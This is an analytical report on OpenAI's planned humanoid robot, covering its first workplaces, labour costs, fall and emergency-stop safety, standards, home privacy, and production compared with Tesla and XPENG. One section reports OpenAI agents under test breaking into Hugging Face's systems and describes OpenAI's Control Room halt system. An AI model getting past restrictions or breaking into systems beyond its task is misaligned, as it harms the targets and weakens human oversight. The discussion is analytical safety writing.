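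Altman has said the robots would work in industry first and then in homes, but he hasn't said whether construction would come before manufacturing. Between May and October, the robots' planned role also grew from supporting skilled workers to doing the building themselves.

Altman has been vague about when robots would later reach homes. In July 2026 he predicted that robots would have a ChatGPT-like moment of mass adoption within two to three years, according to Long Yue's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman looks back on OpenAI's hardest year"). That would be between mid-2028 and mid-2029, slightly earlier than his September remark about robots on the streets suggests. According to The Decoder, a personal robot for everyone is probably many years away.

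### Four workplaces compared

Altman's remarks name industries and not tasks, so the tasks in this table are guesses at what he has in mind.

| Setting | Likely tasks | What helps a robot | What makes it hard | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-center construction | Carrying materials, installing racks, pulling cable | Large numbers of identical parts | Unfinished floors, a layout that changes daily, people everywhere | OpenAI, directly or through contractors |
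| Finished data center | Replacing failed parts, moving equipment | Flat floors, good light, identical racks | Small clips and connectors; a slip can stop a working server | The data center's operator |
| Factory | Loading machines, moving boxes, sorting parts | The same task all day | Keeping up with the line; competing with cheap special-purpose machines | The manufacturer |
| Home | Tidying, laundry, dishes | Nobody minds if it's slow | Every home is different, and children and pets move around in it | The household |

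OpenAI's planned order of workplaces doesn't go from easiest to hardest. A finished data center or a factory would be an easier place to start than a building site, where a new trench may block a path that was clear the day before. Legs would be useful on a building site, but not in most of the industrial jobs OpenAI has in mind.

The word "support" in the May post makes construction more plausible. Electricians read drawings, choose routes and make safe connections, but they also do a lot of fetching and holding. A robot that couldn't do the wiring could still save an electrician time by bringing the right cable to the right room, and dropping a reel wouldn't create a fire risk the way a bad connection could.

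Building sites might also produce better training data than a factory. Sergey Levine objects to industrial data because it's repetitive, but a half-built data center changes every week. The Decoder suspects that training data may be OpenAI's real purpose in robotics, because the company was otherwise shifting its strategy towards apps for AI agents. If so, a messy first workplace would be an advantage, provided that the robot was useful enough to keep on site.

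### OpenAI as its own first customer

A company selling a new robot normally has to persuade customers to tolerate its failures. OpenAI could avoid this by using its robots to build its own data centers. In August 2025 Altman said the company would spend trillions of dollars on them (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). By April 2026, according to the news site Claw Times, OpenAI said that Stargate, its joint venture with SoftBank, had already secured more than the 10 gigawatts of US capacity it had planned for 2029.

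Altman told Collison that OpenAI is also learning to build its own data centers. Building them would let it influence which jobs the robots get, who works near them and how the buildings are laid out. It could also choose cable connectors that a two-fingered gripper can handle.

OpenAI's new structure may help it put the robots to work in its data centers. Greg Brockman took charge of the applied robotics and hardware teams in November 2026. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) described his central role in OpenAI's infrastructure, which included building and managing its data centers. If he still has that role, he could oversee both making the robots and ordering them.

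Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labour, were holding up data centers. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time".

That answer is reasonable for the long run but weak as a choice of first job. Altman attributes the memory shortage to manufacturers' caution about building more factories, after building too many almost bankrupted them. Robots wouldn't remove that caution, although they might reduce it by making factories cheaper. Running a chip factory is also much harder for a robot than carrying cable on a building site.

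The wage bill isn't a strong reason either. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman talks about visiting gigawatt campuses and gives a figure of 10,000 people. Suppose that many people build one campus over two years, each working 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour. Their labour would cost $1.6 billion. Labour for fifty such campuses would cost $80 billion, or 8% of $1 trillion. Robots that halved that bill would save OpenAI about 4% of the trillion.

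Finishing sooner could be worth more than that, because an unfinished data center earns nothing. But robots would speed up the opening only if they did work that was holding up the rest of the project. Installing cable faster, for example, wouldn't help if the site was still waiting for transformers.

OpenAI's use of its own robots would also be limited evidence that they are worth their cost. The company might keep using them for the data, or out of optimism, when a contractor with a fixed budget would have sent them back. A repeat order from an outside builder would be much better evidence.

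### What humanoids do at work now

The humanoids already in workplaces mostly do much simpler work than construction. Figure's robots have loaded parts at BMW, and Agility's Digit moves containers in warehouses. In jobs like these, the robot picks up a familiar object in one known place and puts it down in another.

SAIC-GM's battery line is a useful case because the figures come from the carmaker using the robot. Its humanoid loads 1,000 cells in an eight-hour shift, or one roughly every 29 seconds, while a person takes about 23 seconds. Whether the robot saves much labour depends on how often someone has to clear a jam, which can't be worked out from a daily total.

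In May 2026, Figure's robots nearly matched a person at sorting packages, but the company chose the task and reported the results itself. A customer would also want to know how many parcels the robots sent out with the barcode facing the wrong way.

Tesla can use Optimus in its own factories first, but it still doesn't plan to deliver the robot to outside customers until late 2027. OpenAI could likewise start in its own data centers, but this would probably help it develop the robot's hands only about as much as it has helped Tesla.

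Home robots are further behind. 1X's NEO still relied on a remote operator in late October 2026. Figure's robot tidied rented homes without one, but at the 56% success rate Figure reported, a family that ran it every evening would find toys on the floor about three evenings a week. That might be acceptable for tidying, since a parent can pick up a missed toy in seconds, but it would be much less acceptable for handling a pan on the stove.

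These results support where Altman places homes in his order. They provide very little evidence about construction, because loading cells and sorting parcels involve none of the difficulties of a building site.

### The cost of an hour

A robot doesn't have to match a person to be worth buying if it's cheap enough. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI.

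A robot costs $50,000 and works for 12,000 hours before it wears out, which is three years at 16 hours a day, 250 days a year. The purchase price therefore comes to about $4.20 an hour. One supervisor, who costs $40 an hour, looks after five robots, which adds $8 an hour per robot and brings the total to about $12.20. If the robot works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do an hour of human work, which costs about $24.

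In general, the cost is (P/H + W/n) / s, where P is the robot's price, H its working life in hours, W the supervisor's hourly cost, n the number of robots per supervisor and s the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of an hour of human-equivalent work |
| --- | --- |
| None | $24 |
| The robot costs $25,000 | $20 |
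| The robot costs $100,000, or lasts only 6,000 hours | $33 |
| It works at full human speed | $12 |
| It works at a quarter of human speed | $49 |
| One supervisor for ten robots | $16 |
| One supervisor for every robot | $88 |

A given percentage change in speed affects the result more than the same change in any other input, because every other cost is divided by speed. At 80% of human speed, about the pace of SAIC-GM's robot, the robot in the example would cost about $15 for the work a person does in an hour. If a human worker also costs $40 an hour, the robot is cheaper only above about 30% of human speed.

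But supervision varies far more between robots in practice, so I treat it as the most important assumption. A robot with a full-time operator, as NEO had, is in the bottom row. Even if that robot were free, the cost would only fall from $88 to $80. For robots working at half speed to cost less than a $40 worker, each supervisor has to manage at least three of them. Until a company can show that ratio, falling hardware prices hardly matter, though they get most of the attention in coverage of humanoids.

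The example leaves out some costs. At 500 watts and 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs less than 8 cents an hour. Replacing the hands could cost much more. If a $2,000 pair lasted 1,000 hours, replacements would add $4 to each hour of human-equivalent work. The customer also has to pay for installation, repairs and any damage the robot causes.

For OpenAI, the main cost left out could be computing. The best RoboDojo setup with GPT-6 Astra cost at least $12.53 per attempt. Apple's successful trials with Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 280 seconds, or about 13 an hour. Combining these figures gives roughly $160 for each hour the robot runs, though this is a crude estimate because they come from different models and tests. Even if the price fell tenfold, computing would cost $16 an hour, more than the robot and its share of the supervisor's time combined. Computing should cost far less for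 a robot that repeats one job, but an assistant that takes new requests from electricians all day would be closer to these estimates.

Home use also raises the hardware cost per hour. A $20,000 robot that works two hours a day for five years runs for 3,650 hours, at about $5.50 an hour. It costs less than half as much as the robot in the example, but each hour of its work costs more because it is idle most of the day.

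### Construction and factory workers

In the same example, five robots at half speed do the work of two and a half people and need one supervisor. A site that gave robots the work of 100 people would need 200 robots and 40 supervisors, which is 60 fewer jobs before counting the technicians who repair the robots. The 40 supervisors might not come from the original 100 workers, and if they can work remotely, they might not even be in the same country.

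Altman makes nearly the opposite argument. He has said that "a very sad future would be where computers can do these incredible things" while people are left to do the physical work, such as building the data centers, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*. On this view, robots would free people from doing physical work for computers. The argument is about which jobs are worth having, and it leaves open how an electrician's labourer would earn a living instead.

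Altman seems aware of the problem. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he criticises the AI industry for offering the public a future that sounds like "I will have no job". According to Huxiu's summary, he would rather give people tools to shape their own lives than leave them at home on a basic income while a few people in San Francisco decide the future. It's easier to see how such tools would help someone with a laptop than someone whose job is carrying conduit.

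Humanoid makers argue that their robots will take dangerous jobs that nearly everyone leaves within a year or two. Some of those jobs are surely bad for people's backs, and nobody should miss them. But people may also leave because the pay is poor or because the job helped them get a better one. The first robots would probably fetch and hold things, which is how some apprentices start learning a trade.

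The effect of early robots depends largely on whether building sites are short of workers. If they are, the robots would mostly help crews finish more work, and skilled workers could gain. But Collison's question assumed that permits and parts were what limited data center construction, and Altman's reported reply was about making more parts, not about a shortage of workers. If Collison is right, robots on site wouldn't get many more data centers built, and the savings would have to come mainly from employing fewer people.

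## Keeping people safe around the robot

OpenAI's robots would weigh about as much as the workers who share a site with them. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering body IEEE. Of the makers surveyed, all but 1X and Clone cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

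### Falls, trapped fingers and batteries

A robot that loses its balance can take a quick step to recover, but only if its sensors, software and motors are all working. If one of them fails, the robot may fall stiffly, like a pole. If its centre of mass were 1 metre up and it started with a lean of 1 degree, it would reach the floor in about 1.7 seconds, and its head would hit at roughly 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more gently, but 66 kg would still land on whatever was underneath. Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people, who are least able to get out of the way or push the robot off.

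The main difference between a humanoid and a collaborative robot is that a humanoid can fall. A collaborative robot is usually an arm that limits its own force so that it can work near people. A bolted-down arm can hurt only someone within its reach, but a humanoid can tip over onto a person it wasn't working with. Prather and Keller add that some future jobs, such as helping an elderly person out of bed, go beyond what the standard for collaborative robots allows.

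Joints can also trap fingers. An elbow that delivers 48 newton-metres would press with 960 newtons, about the weight of a 98 kg person, on a finger caught 5 cm from its axis. Soft covers over the gaps and software that makes the joint yield both help. But the high gear ratio that makes a small motor strong also makes the joint hard to pull open by hand, so switching the robot off may leave the finger stuck.

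A fall can damage the battery as well. A crushed or pierced lithium-ion cell can overheat and set off the cells next to it. An emergency stop can disconnect the battery from the motors, but the energy stays in the cells. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. The sparks are a good reason to put the battery in a strong case despite the added weight, although they don't show that the battery was at fault.

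### Why the emergency stop is a problem

A factory arm's emergency stop is simple because the arm is safe with its power off. The button cuts power to the motors, brakes clamp the joints, and the arm stays where it is. Engineers call this a category 0 stop.

A two-legged robot stays up because its motors keep correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power and the joints go limp, the robot collapses. If the stop locks the joints with brakes instead, the robot can't take a step, and it topples unless its weight is over its feet. The person pressing the stop button is often standing close to the malfunctioning robot, where it is likely to fall.

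A category 1 stop brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting its power, which gives a humanoid time to sit or kneel. Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its two-legged Digit in March 2025, along with an emergency button on the robot, another on a wireless handset, and a safety PLC (a separate computer for safety functions). According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer, told an audience at the Automate trade show that the humanoid industry lacked even "that easy big red button".

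A category 1 stop needs working motors, sensors and balance software, but a fault in one of those may be why someone pressed the button. A designer can have the safety computer cut the power anyway if the robot hasn't sat down within, say, two seconds. The robot may then fall, though perhaps from a lower position.

Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, is designed to make the emergency stop button less necessary. It detects people with its cameras and an on-board Nvidia computer, then moves aside, stops or sits down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues for this kind of graded response, in which a robot slows down, reroutes or pauses before resorting to a full emergency stop.

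Graded responses need space, however. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, and the robot takes two seconds to detect them and sit, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot could also fall across 1.6 metres of floor, so it has to detect the person from almost 5 metres away. Few hallways have that much clear space, though most parts of a warehouse do.

### What the standards cover

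ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation in a workplace. The standard emphasises inherently safe design, protective measures and rigorous risk assessment, according to *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier on Security, 2023). A designer first removes hazards, for instance by limiting force, and then adds fences, scanners or stops for those that remain. The installer has to assess the risks of the whole job, including the tool and the load. ISO revised the standard in 2025, but it still suits a robot arm bolted in place much better than a walking robot.

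BSI, the British standards body, sets out the gaps in its description of the proposal for a new standard:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around | In force |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must actively balance | In force |
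| ISO 13482 | Personal and household robots | Industrial sites | In force |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Homes and public places | Draft |

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap in safety standards for humanoids in workplaces. It covers mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting on a draft. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That schedule would put publication around mid-2028, after OpenAI's planned 2027 demonstration.

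Some humanoids will probably leave their enclosures before then. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected this within 18 months of October 2026, or by about April 2028. Companies can still assess the risks themselves, as Agility evidently has, but customers won't have a finished standard to check those assessments against.

The draft covers robots in industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a data center would qualify and a home would not. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that a person steers throughout. It also doesn't seem to cover a robot on a wide wheeled base that stays up without power, which avoids the worst of the stopping problem. Once ISO publishes part 1, it will cover only the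 robot itself. Part 2, on installing robots for particular jobs, is to follow separately.

None of this prevents a demonstration, because OpenAI could hang its robot from an overhead tether and keep everyone off the demonstration floor.

### Unsafe instructions and unsafe plans

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

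A robot can keep its balance and still pour boiling water from a kettle onto someone. The fast controllers that keep it balanced follow whatever targets a higher-level model sets, and a target joint angle doesn't indicate whether a mug or a hand is under the kettle.

The model may misinterpret an instruction, for example by throwing away somebody's medicine when told to "clear the counter". It may interpret an instruction correctly but follow it in a dangerous way, such as by carrying a knife past a child at eye level. A person may also deliberately ask the robot to do something harmful.

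Chatbot training helps mainly with deliberate misuse, because a request for a bomb recipe is harmful wherever someone types it. Robots also need to judge the situation around them. A reasonable request can become "dangerous because of what's in the room", the roboticist Pappas says in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. Its proposals include clearer written rules for the model, sometimes called an AI constitution. A rule against hurting people works only if the model notices when someone could be hurt, for example when a person's hand is in the robot's way.

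These are reasons to expect mistakes, but a buyer can't tell from them how often mistakes will happen. A buyer can't tell from a success rate either, because a robot can hurt someone while successfully completing a task.

A useful safety test would give the robot pairs of requests with the same words in different scenes, one safe and one dangerous. The testers would count how often it went ahead in the dangerous scene and how often it refused in the safe one, because a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first count. They should also record separately whether the model agreed to a harmful request and whether the robot carried it out, because a robot that agreed but was too clumsy to succeed could do harm once its hands were improved.

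Even a low error rate could matter in a home. Suppose a household makes 20 requests a day and 1 in 100 is dangerous in context. That is 73 dangerous requests a year, and a robot that misjudged 5% of them would make three or four serious mistakes. Testers would need to see the robot handle about 300 dangerous scenes without a mistake to show, at 95% confidence, that its error rate in such scenes was below 1%.

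### The Hugging Face break-in and the 35-second halt

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman later told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*) that people shouldn't project "all sorts of things" onto one incident, but that caution was "extremely warranted".

The incident matters for robots because OpenAI now hopes to control them with the same general-purpose models that power its software agents. A model that gets around restrictions to finish a computer task might do the same when controlling a robot, where the restriction could be a speed limit, a locked door or a person saying "stop". The risk would be greater in data centers, where security depends partly on keeping people away from the machines, because a repair robot would be allowed near the machines and able to handle them.

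Still, the break-in is weak evidence about how a robot would behave. The agents attacked through software, which these models are very good at, whereas Apple's arm needed almost five minutes for an average tabletop task. A supervisor can also see a robot walking towards the wrong rack. For the next few years, a robot seems much more likely to injure someone by misjudging a grasp or falling than by pursuing a plan of its own.

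OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping the company's models when monitoring raises an alarm. The system, built for research computing rather than robots, tracks model workloads across OpenAI's research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That may be fast enough for an agent whose attack takes hours, but in 35 seconds a robot walking at 1 metre a second covers 35 metres, and a hand moving at the same speed reaches a face 30 cm away in 0.3 seconds. A robot therefore needs limits on speed and force in its own hardware, which no command from the model can override.

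Control Room also stops the model's output if Control Room itself fails. That is a sensible default for software, but on a robot it raises a smaller version of the emergency-stop problem. With layered control, the robot could keep its balance after the large model's output stopped, but it might be holding a pan of hot oil at the time, and its lower layers would need to be able to put the pan down.

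### Cameras, microphones and operators in the home

A home robot needs cameras to work and microphones to take spoken requests, and it carries both wherever it goes. Prather and Keller warn that constant sensing and a network connection make humanoids potential surveillance tools, and also targets for anyone who wants to take control of them. A stranger who hacks a humanoid could not only watch a family, as with a security camera, but also make the robot open the front door.

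Safety is a more personal concern when a robot has remote operators, because the household may not know them. According to robotics researchers writing for ScienceAlert, people in a control centre can operate Tesla's Optimus, whereas the user of a Unitree H1 holds a joystick. The household will usually know the person with the joystick.

1X has been fairly open about NEO's remote operators, so buyers can decide whether to accept them. A household would also want to know whether an operator can connect without permission, whether the software hides faces, how long the company keeps recordings and whether it trains models on them. Visitors and children usually haven't agreed to the remote access, the recording or the training.

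OpenAI's preference for a large general-purpose model could make privacy harder to protect. GPT-6 Astra is too big to run on a robot, so pictures of the home would have to go to a data center. If a robot with a head camera and two wrist cameras sent one image from each every 20 seconds, it would send 1,080 images during two hours of chores. A small control model running on the robot could keep most of those images in the house.

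Using a fleet to collect training data also conflicts with privacy, because recordings from many different homes are useful partly for showing how people really live. OpenAI could pay volunteers for recordings, as Figure does, and leave customers' homes out of its training data, but it would then lose some of the cheap data that makes owning the robots attractive.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has published a good deal about the safety of its models. Under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model that reached the highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with models that fall under the EU's AI Act. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse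 after release.

Some of this would carry over to a robot's software. For example, a system that checks requests for misuse could do so before the robot moves. The body also needs rules for how hard a hand may press and what the robot does when its connection drops. OpenAI hasn't disclosed a prototype or a specification, so outsiders can't judge its robot on either point. Encouragingly, OpenAI's firmware job advert covers safe states.

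Safety will also depend on who can keep a robot behind a fence when the product team wants it out. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic AI risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary. In November, OpenAI dissolved its robotics team too. Spreading safety work among the people who build the product can catch problems earlier, but it leaves fewer people whose main job is to object.

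Altman told Axios that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from now on. If the robot depends on the company's newest models, a delay to those models could also delay the robot.

### The case for starting in controlled workplaces

Altman's plan to put robots in industry before homes makes sense for safety reasons. An employer can keep out children, train everyone who comes near the robot and mark the floor where it walks. If it falls, a technician can deal with it. Agility's Digit has carried baskets at a Schaeffler car-parts factory behind a plexiglass barrier, because that version couldn't detect people nearby.

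The humanoid that ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 had similar protection. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that it had its own lane on a pre-mapped course, with a support crew following behind. The organisers could let a fast robot run near the public because they kept it apart from other runners.

Homes allow very little of this. In Koetsier's account, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit describes homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects, and argues that robots have to learn from every failure there. Makers of self-driving cars have spent billions of dollars and more than a decade building systems that learn from failures this way, and Cass puts humanoids about ten years behind. iMerit sells data services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the description of a family home is hard to dispute.

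A controlled workplace also reduces privacy problems. An employer can tell staff where the cameras are and keep the robot out of break rooms, but an electrician who objects to being recorded may have to find another job.

The safety benefit of this order depends on which workplace comes first. A finished data center has few people in it and controls who gets in. A data center under construction may keep the public out just as strictly, so the draft standard could apply to it, but crews from several companies work there, and many of them may never have encountered the robot. To get the safety benefit, OpenAI should start with repairs at finished data centers before moving to construction. Thousands of hours without an injury among trained technicians would be good evidence for expanding to other workplaces, but much weaker evidence that the robot is safe around a toddler who grabs its leg.

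## Making humanoids in volume: OpenAI against Tesla, XPENG and others

OpenAI could start a trial in one of its data centers with a few dozen hand-built robots, but making a personal robot for everyone would require factories. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, said that building a prototype, designing a product fit for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges", according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

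### From one robot to thousands

Engineers first have to freeze the design, which means they stop changing it. Suppose a workshop can machine one aluminium forearm for $300. A mould might cost $100,000 and cut the cost of each forearm to $10, so it would pay for itself after about 345 forearms. (The worked examples in this section are illustrations.) If someone moves a screw hole after the first hundred, the company has to alter the mould or scrap it. Moulds, fixtures and assembly machines made for one design are called tooling. A company whose robot hands keep breaking can't safely order tooling for them.

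Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the weakest link in the supply chain will limit output, as Huxiu reports. With that many parts, even a fault rate of one in 10,000 would leave only 37% of robots with no faulty parts. To raise that to 90%, suppliers would have to cut the fault rate to about one in 100,000.

Engineers then test robots from the real production line, a stage called production validation, because a robot that worked when experts assembled it may not work when it is built in a factory. After that, the factory has to test every robot it ships. At 20,000 robots a week, a two-hour test would require about 240 test stands running day and night.

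Repair is easy to forget because a demonstration doesn't need it. If 10,000 robots work 16 hours a day and each breaks down once every 1,000 working hours, technicians will have to fix 160 breakdowns a day. A hand that comes off with four bolts would make that manageable, but designers have to plan for it before the design is frozen.

Humanoid programmes have stalled at different stages. Tesla has had trouble with its robot's hand and with suppliers. Boston Dynamics first showed Atlas in 2013 and used it in research for more than a decade. AgiBot and its Chinese rival Unitree can make robots by the thousand but have sold relatively few for ordinary work.

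### How many humanoids companies ship, and who gets them

Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Chinese companies made 95% of them, or more than 23,000, and Chinese customers bought about 78%, or just over 19,000. Reports sometimes confuse the two shares. For example, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) gives the number sold in China as China's shipments.

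About 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances and displays, or government data-collection centres, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments neared 25,000 in the first half, with 19,000 in China alone"). That is roughly 17,000 robots, which leaves fewer than 8,000 for factories, shops, warehouses and homes combined. The first group's share was 83.8% in 2025, so shipments for ordinary work are growing faster than the rest. Data-collection centres buy robots mainly to record training data for other robots, and their demand could fall once the centres are equipped.

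Counterpoint, another research firm, reports that 19% of humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 were for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics (Yang Liang, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, "Global humanoid shipments rose nearly 300% in the first half of 2026"). Manufacturing and logistics, the uses closest to Altman's plan, together account for about 4,000 robots. UBTech, which sells mostly to car and electronics factories, delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the half-year and has raised its 2026 target to 5,000.

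Nobody has a reliable total, though. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three of the estimates below, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026) gives the highest.

| Who counted | First half of 2026 | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | World |
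| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 | China, put at 97% of the world total |

The research firms disagree even about single companies. IDC puts Unitree's shipments at about 5,000 humanoids, while Counterpoint puts them at more than 7,000. The firms may differ on whether to include small or wheeled robots, or on when a robot counts as shipped. The two highest figures come from bodies that represent the industry, so IDC and Counterpoint are probably more reliable.

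### The makers compared

The dates in this table are for public announcements and showings, since private prototypes came earlier. Italics mark targets.

| Maker | Announced; first robot shown | Made or shipped by late 2026 | Price | Main users | Controlling AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2026; none yet | No disclosed prototype. *Demo in 2027* | None | *Infrastructure and manufacturing first* | Its own general-purpose models |
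| Tesla (Optimus) | 2021; 2022 | Several hundred a week in August. *Outside deliveries in late 2027* | Not yet on sale | Tesla | Its own |
| XPENG (IRON) | 2024; 2024 | First robot off the line in September. *Production from January 2027* | *Due at launch in the second quarter of 2027* | *XPENG's stores* | Its own, on its own chips |
| Figure | 2023; 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | BMW | Its own since 2025 |
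| 1X (NEO) | 2023; 2024 | Unclear | About $20,000 | Households | Its own, with remote operators |
| Boston Dynamics (Atlas) | 2013; 2013, electric version in 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Its owner, Hyundai | Its own and Google DeepMind's |
| Unitree | 2023; 2023 | 5,000 to 7,000 in half a year | $16,000 for the G1 at its 2024 launch | Researchers, performers | Its own; buyers can add theirs |
| AgiBot | 2023; 2023 | 8,600 to 9,700 in half a year; 20,000 in total | About $31,000 of revenue per robot | Entertainment, shops, some factories | Mostly its own |

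IDC's figures limit how large the unclear entries can be. If Chinese companies made 95% of the robots, everyone else shipped only about 1,250 in six months, so Figure, 1X and Boston Dynamics can't have shipped many between them. IDC probably didn't count robots that Tesla built for itself. The AgiBot price is also an estimate, calculated by dividing the company's first-half revenue of almost $300 million by the 9,700 robots it shipped. The estimate is too high if AgiBot earned much from anything else.

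### Tesla's five years with Optimus

Tesla announced Optimus in 2021 and showed a prototype in 2022, as Song recounts. It missed its 2025 target of about 10,000 robots. In early May 2026 it stopped making the Model S and Model X at its factory in Fremont, California, and converted their line to Optimus. Citing The Information, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. At 400 a week, Tesla would take almost six months to build as many robots as it had planned for 2025.

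On 21 October Tesla announced that the first robots to meet its mass-production quality standard had come off the line. It left the Optimus capacity entry in its results blank and did not disclose output, orders or revenue. According to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), Musk told investors that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line for a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer". A million a year is one robot every 32 seconds around the clock, compared with one every 25 minutes at 400 a week.

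The line is impressive, but Tesla built it before it had finished the robot. Parts of the design are still changing, and a Tesla engineer told investors that the custom gears and the hand still raise reliability concerns. Lambert's September article describes misaligned parts on the line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality in volume. Tesla is producing V3 but plans to sell a different version, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

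Most of the V3 robots are for testing, training and data collection. A few do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas of Tesla's factories. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. It could therefore build 20,000 robots in 2027 without selling any, so its production figures will be a poor guide to demand.

Musk's most recent date for large-scale production of Optimus is around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla hopes to make its first deliveries to outside customers at about the same time, six years after it announced the robot. In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed would come out within a month or two.

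Lambert thinks XPENG and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. That may be true of the robots themselves, but Tesla was making hundreds a week before XPENG had begun volume production.

### XPENG's two years with IRON

XPENG first showed IRON in November 2024. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, took direct charge of the robot business to speed up production, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026). Three months later the company opened a production line, and the first IRON assembled there walked off the line. XPENG reported that it had automated more than 80% of the core processes, and it aimed for mass production by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

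In late November, He Xiaopeng postponed the start of production to January 2027. IRON will "intern" in XPENG's Chinese stores in the first quarter and go on sale in the second, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). The delay of a few weeks is minor compared with Tesla's. But the schedule doesn't include a number of robots, so XPENG could meet it with a small batch.

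XPENG has also chosen easier work. IRON will start as a shopping guide and tour guide, and later train people, host events and present livestreams. None of these jobs needs much from the robot's hands, which He admits are at an early stage. The robot "certainly won't be a perfect employee," He said. It can't work in the rain, and it runs for an hour and a half on a 20-minute charge, so it could work at most about 80% of the time.

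So XPENG may sell a humanoid before solving the problem that is delaying Tesla. If it does, that will show that a car company can assemble a complicated robot reliably and that some businesses want a walking guide, but not that anyone can mass-produce a humanoid that works with its hands.

XPENG has nevertheless invested heavily in IRON. Its 2026 spending on robot research and development is approaching 3 billion yuan (about $450 million), and nearly 10,000 people from its car business are supporting the work.

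### What these timelines suggest for OpenAI

Tesla needed about a year to go from an announcement to a prototype. Altman announced OpenAI's humanoid in August 2026, so a demonstration at the end of 2027 would come 16 months later. OpenAI had also been advertising for robot hardware engineers since early 2025, which gives it almost three years in all. Tesla started with experienced motor engineers and its own factories, but OpenAI can buy components and complete robots that weren't available in 2021, so a working humanoid in 2027 is quite plausible. If OpenAI misses the date, it will probably be because it gave the work too few people or too little money after the reorganisation.

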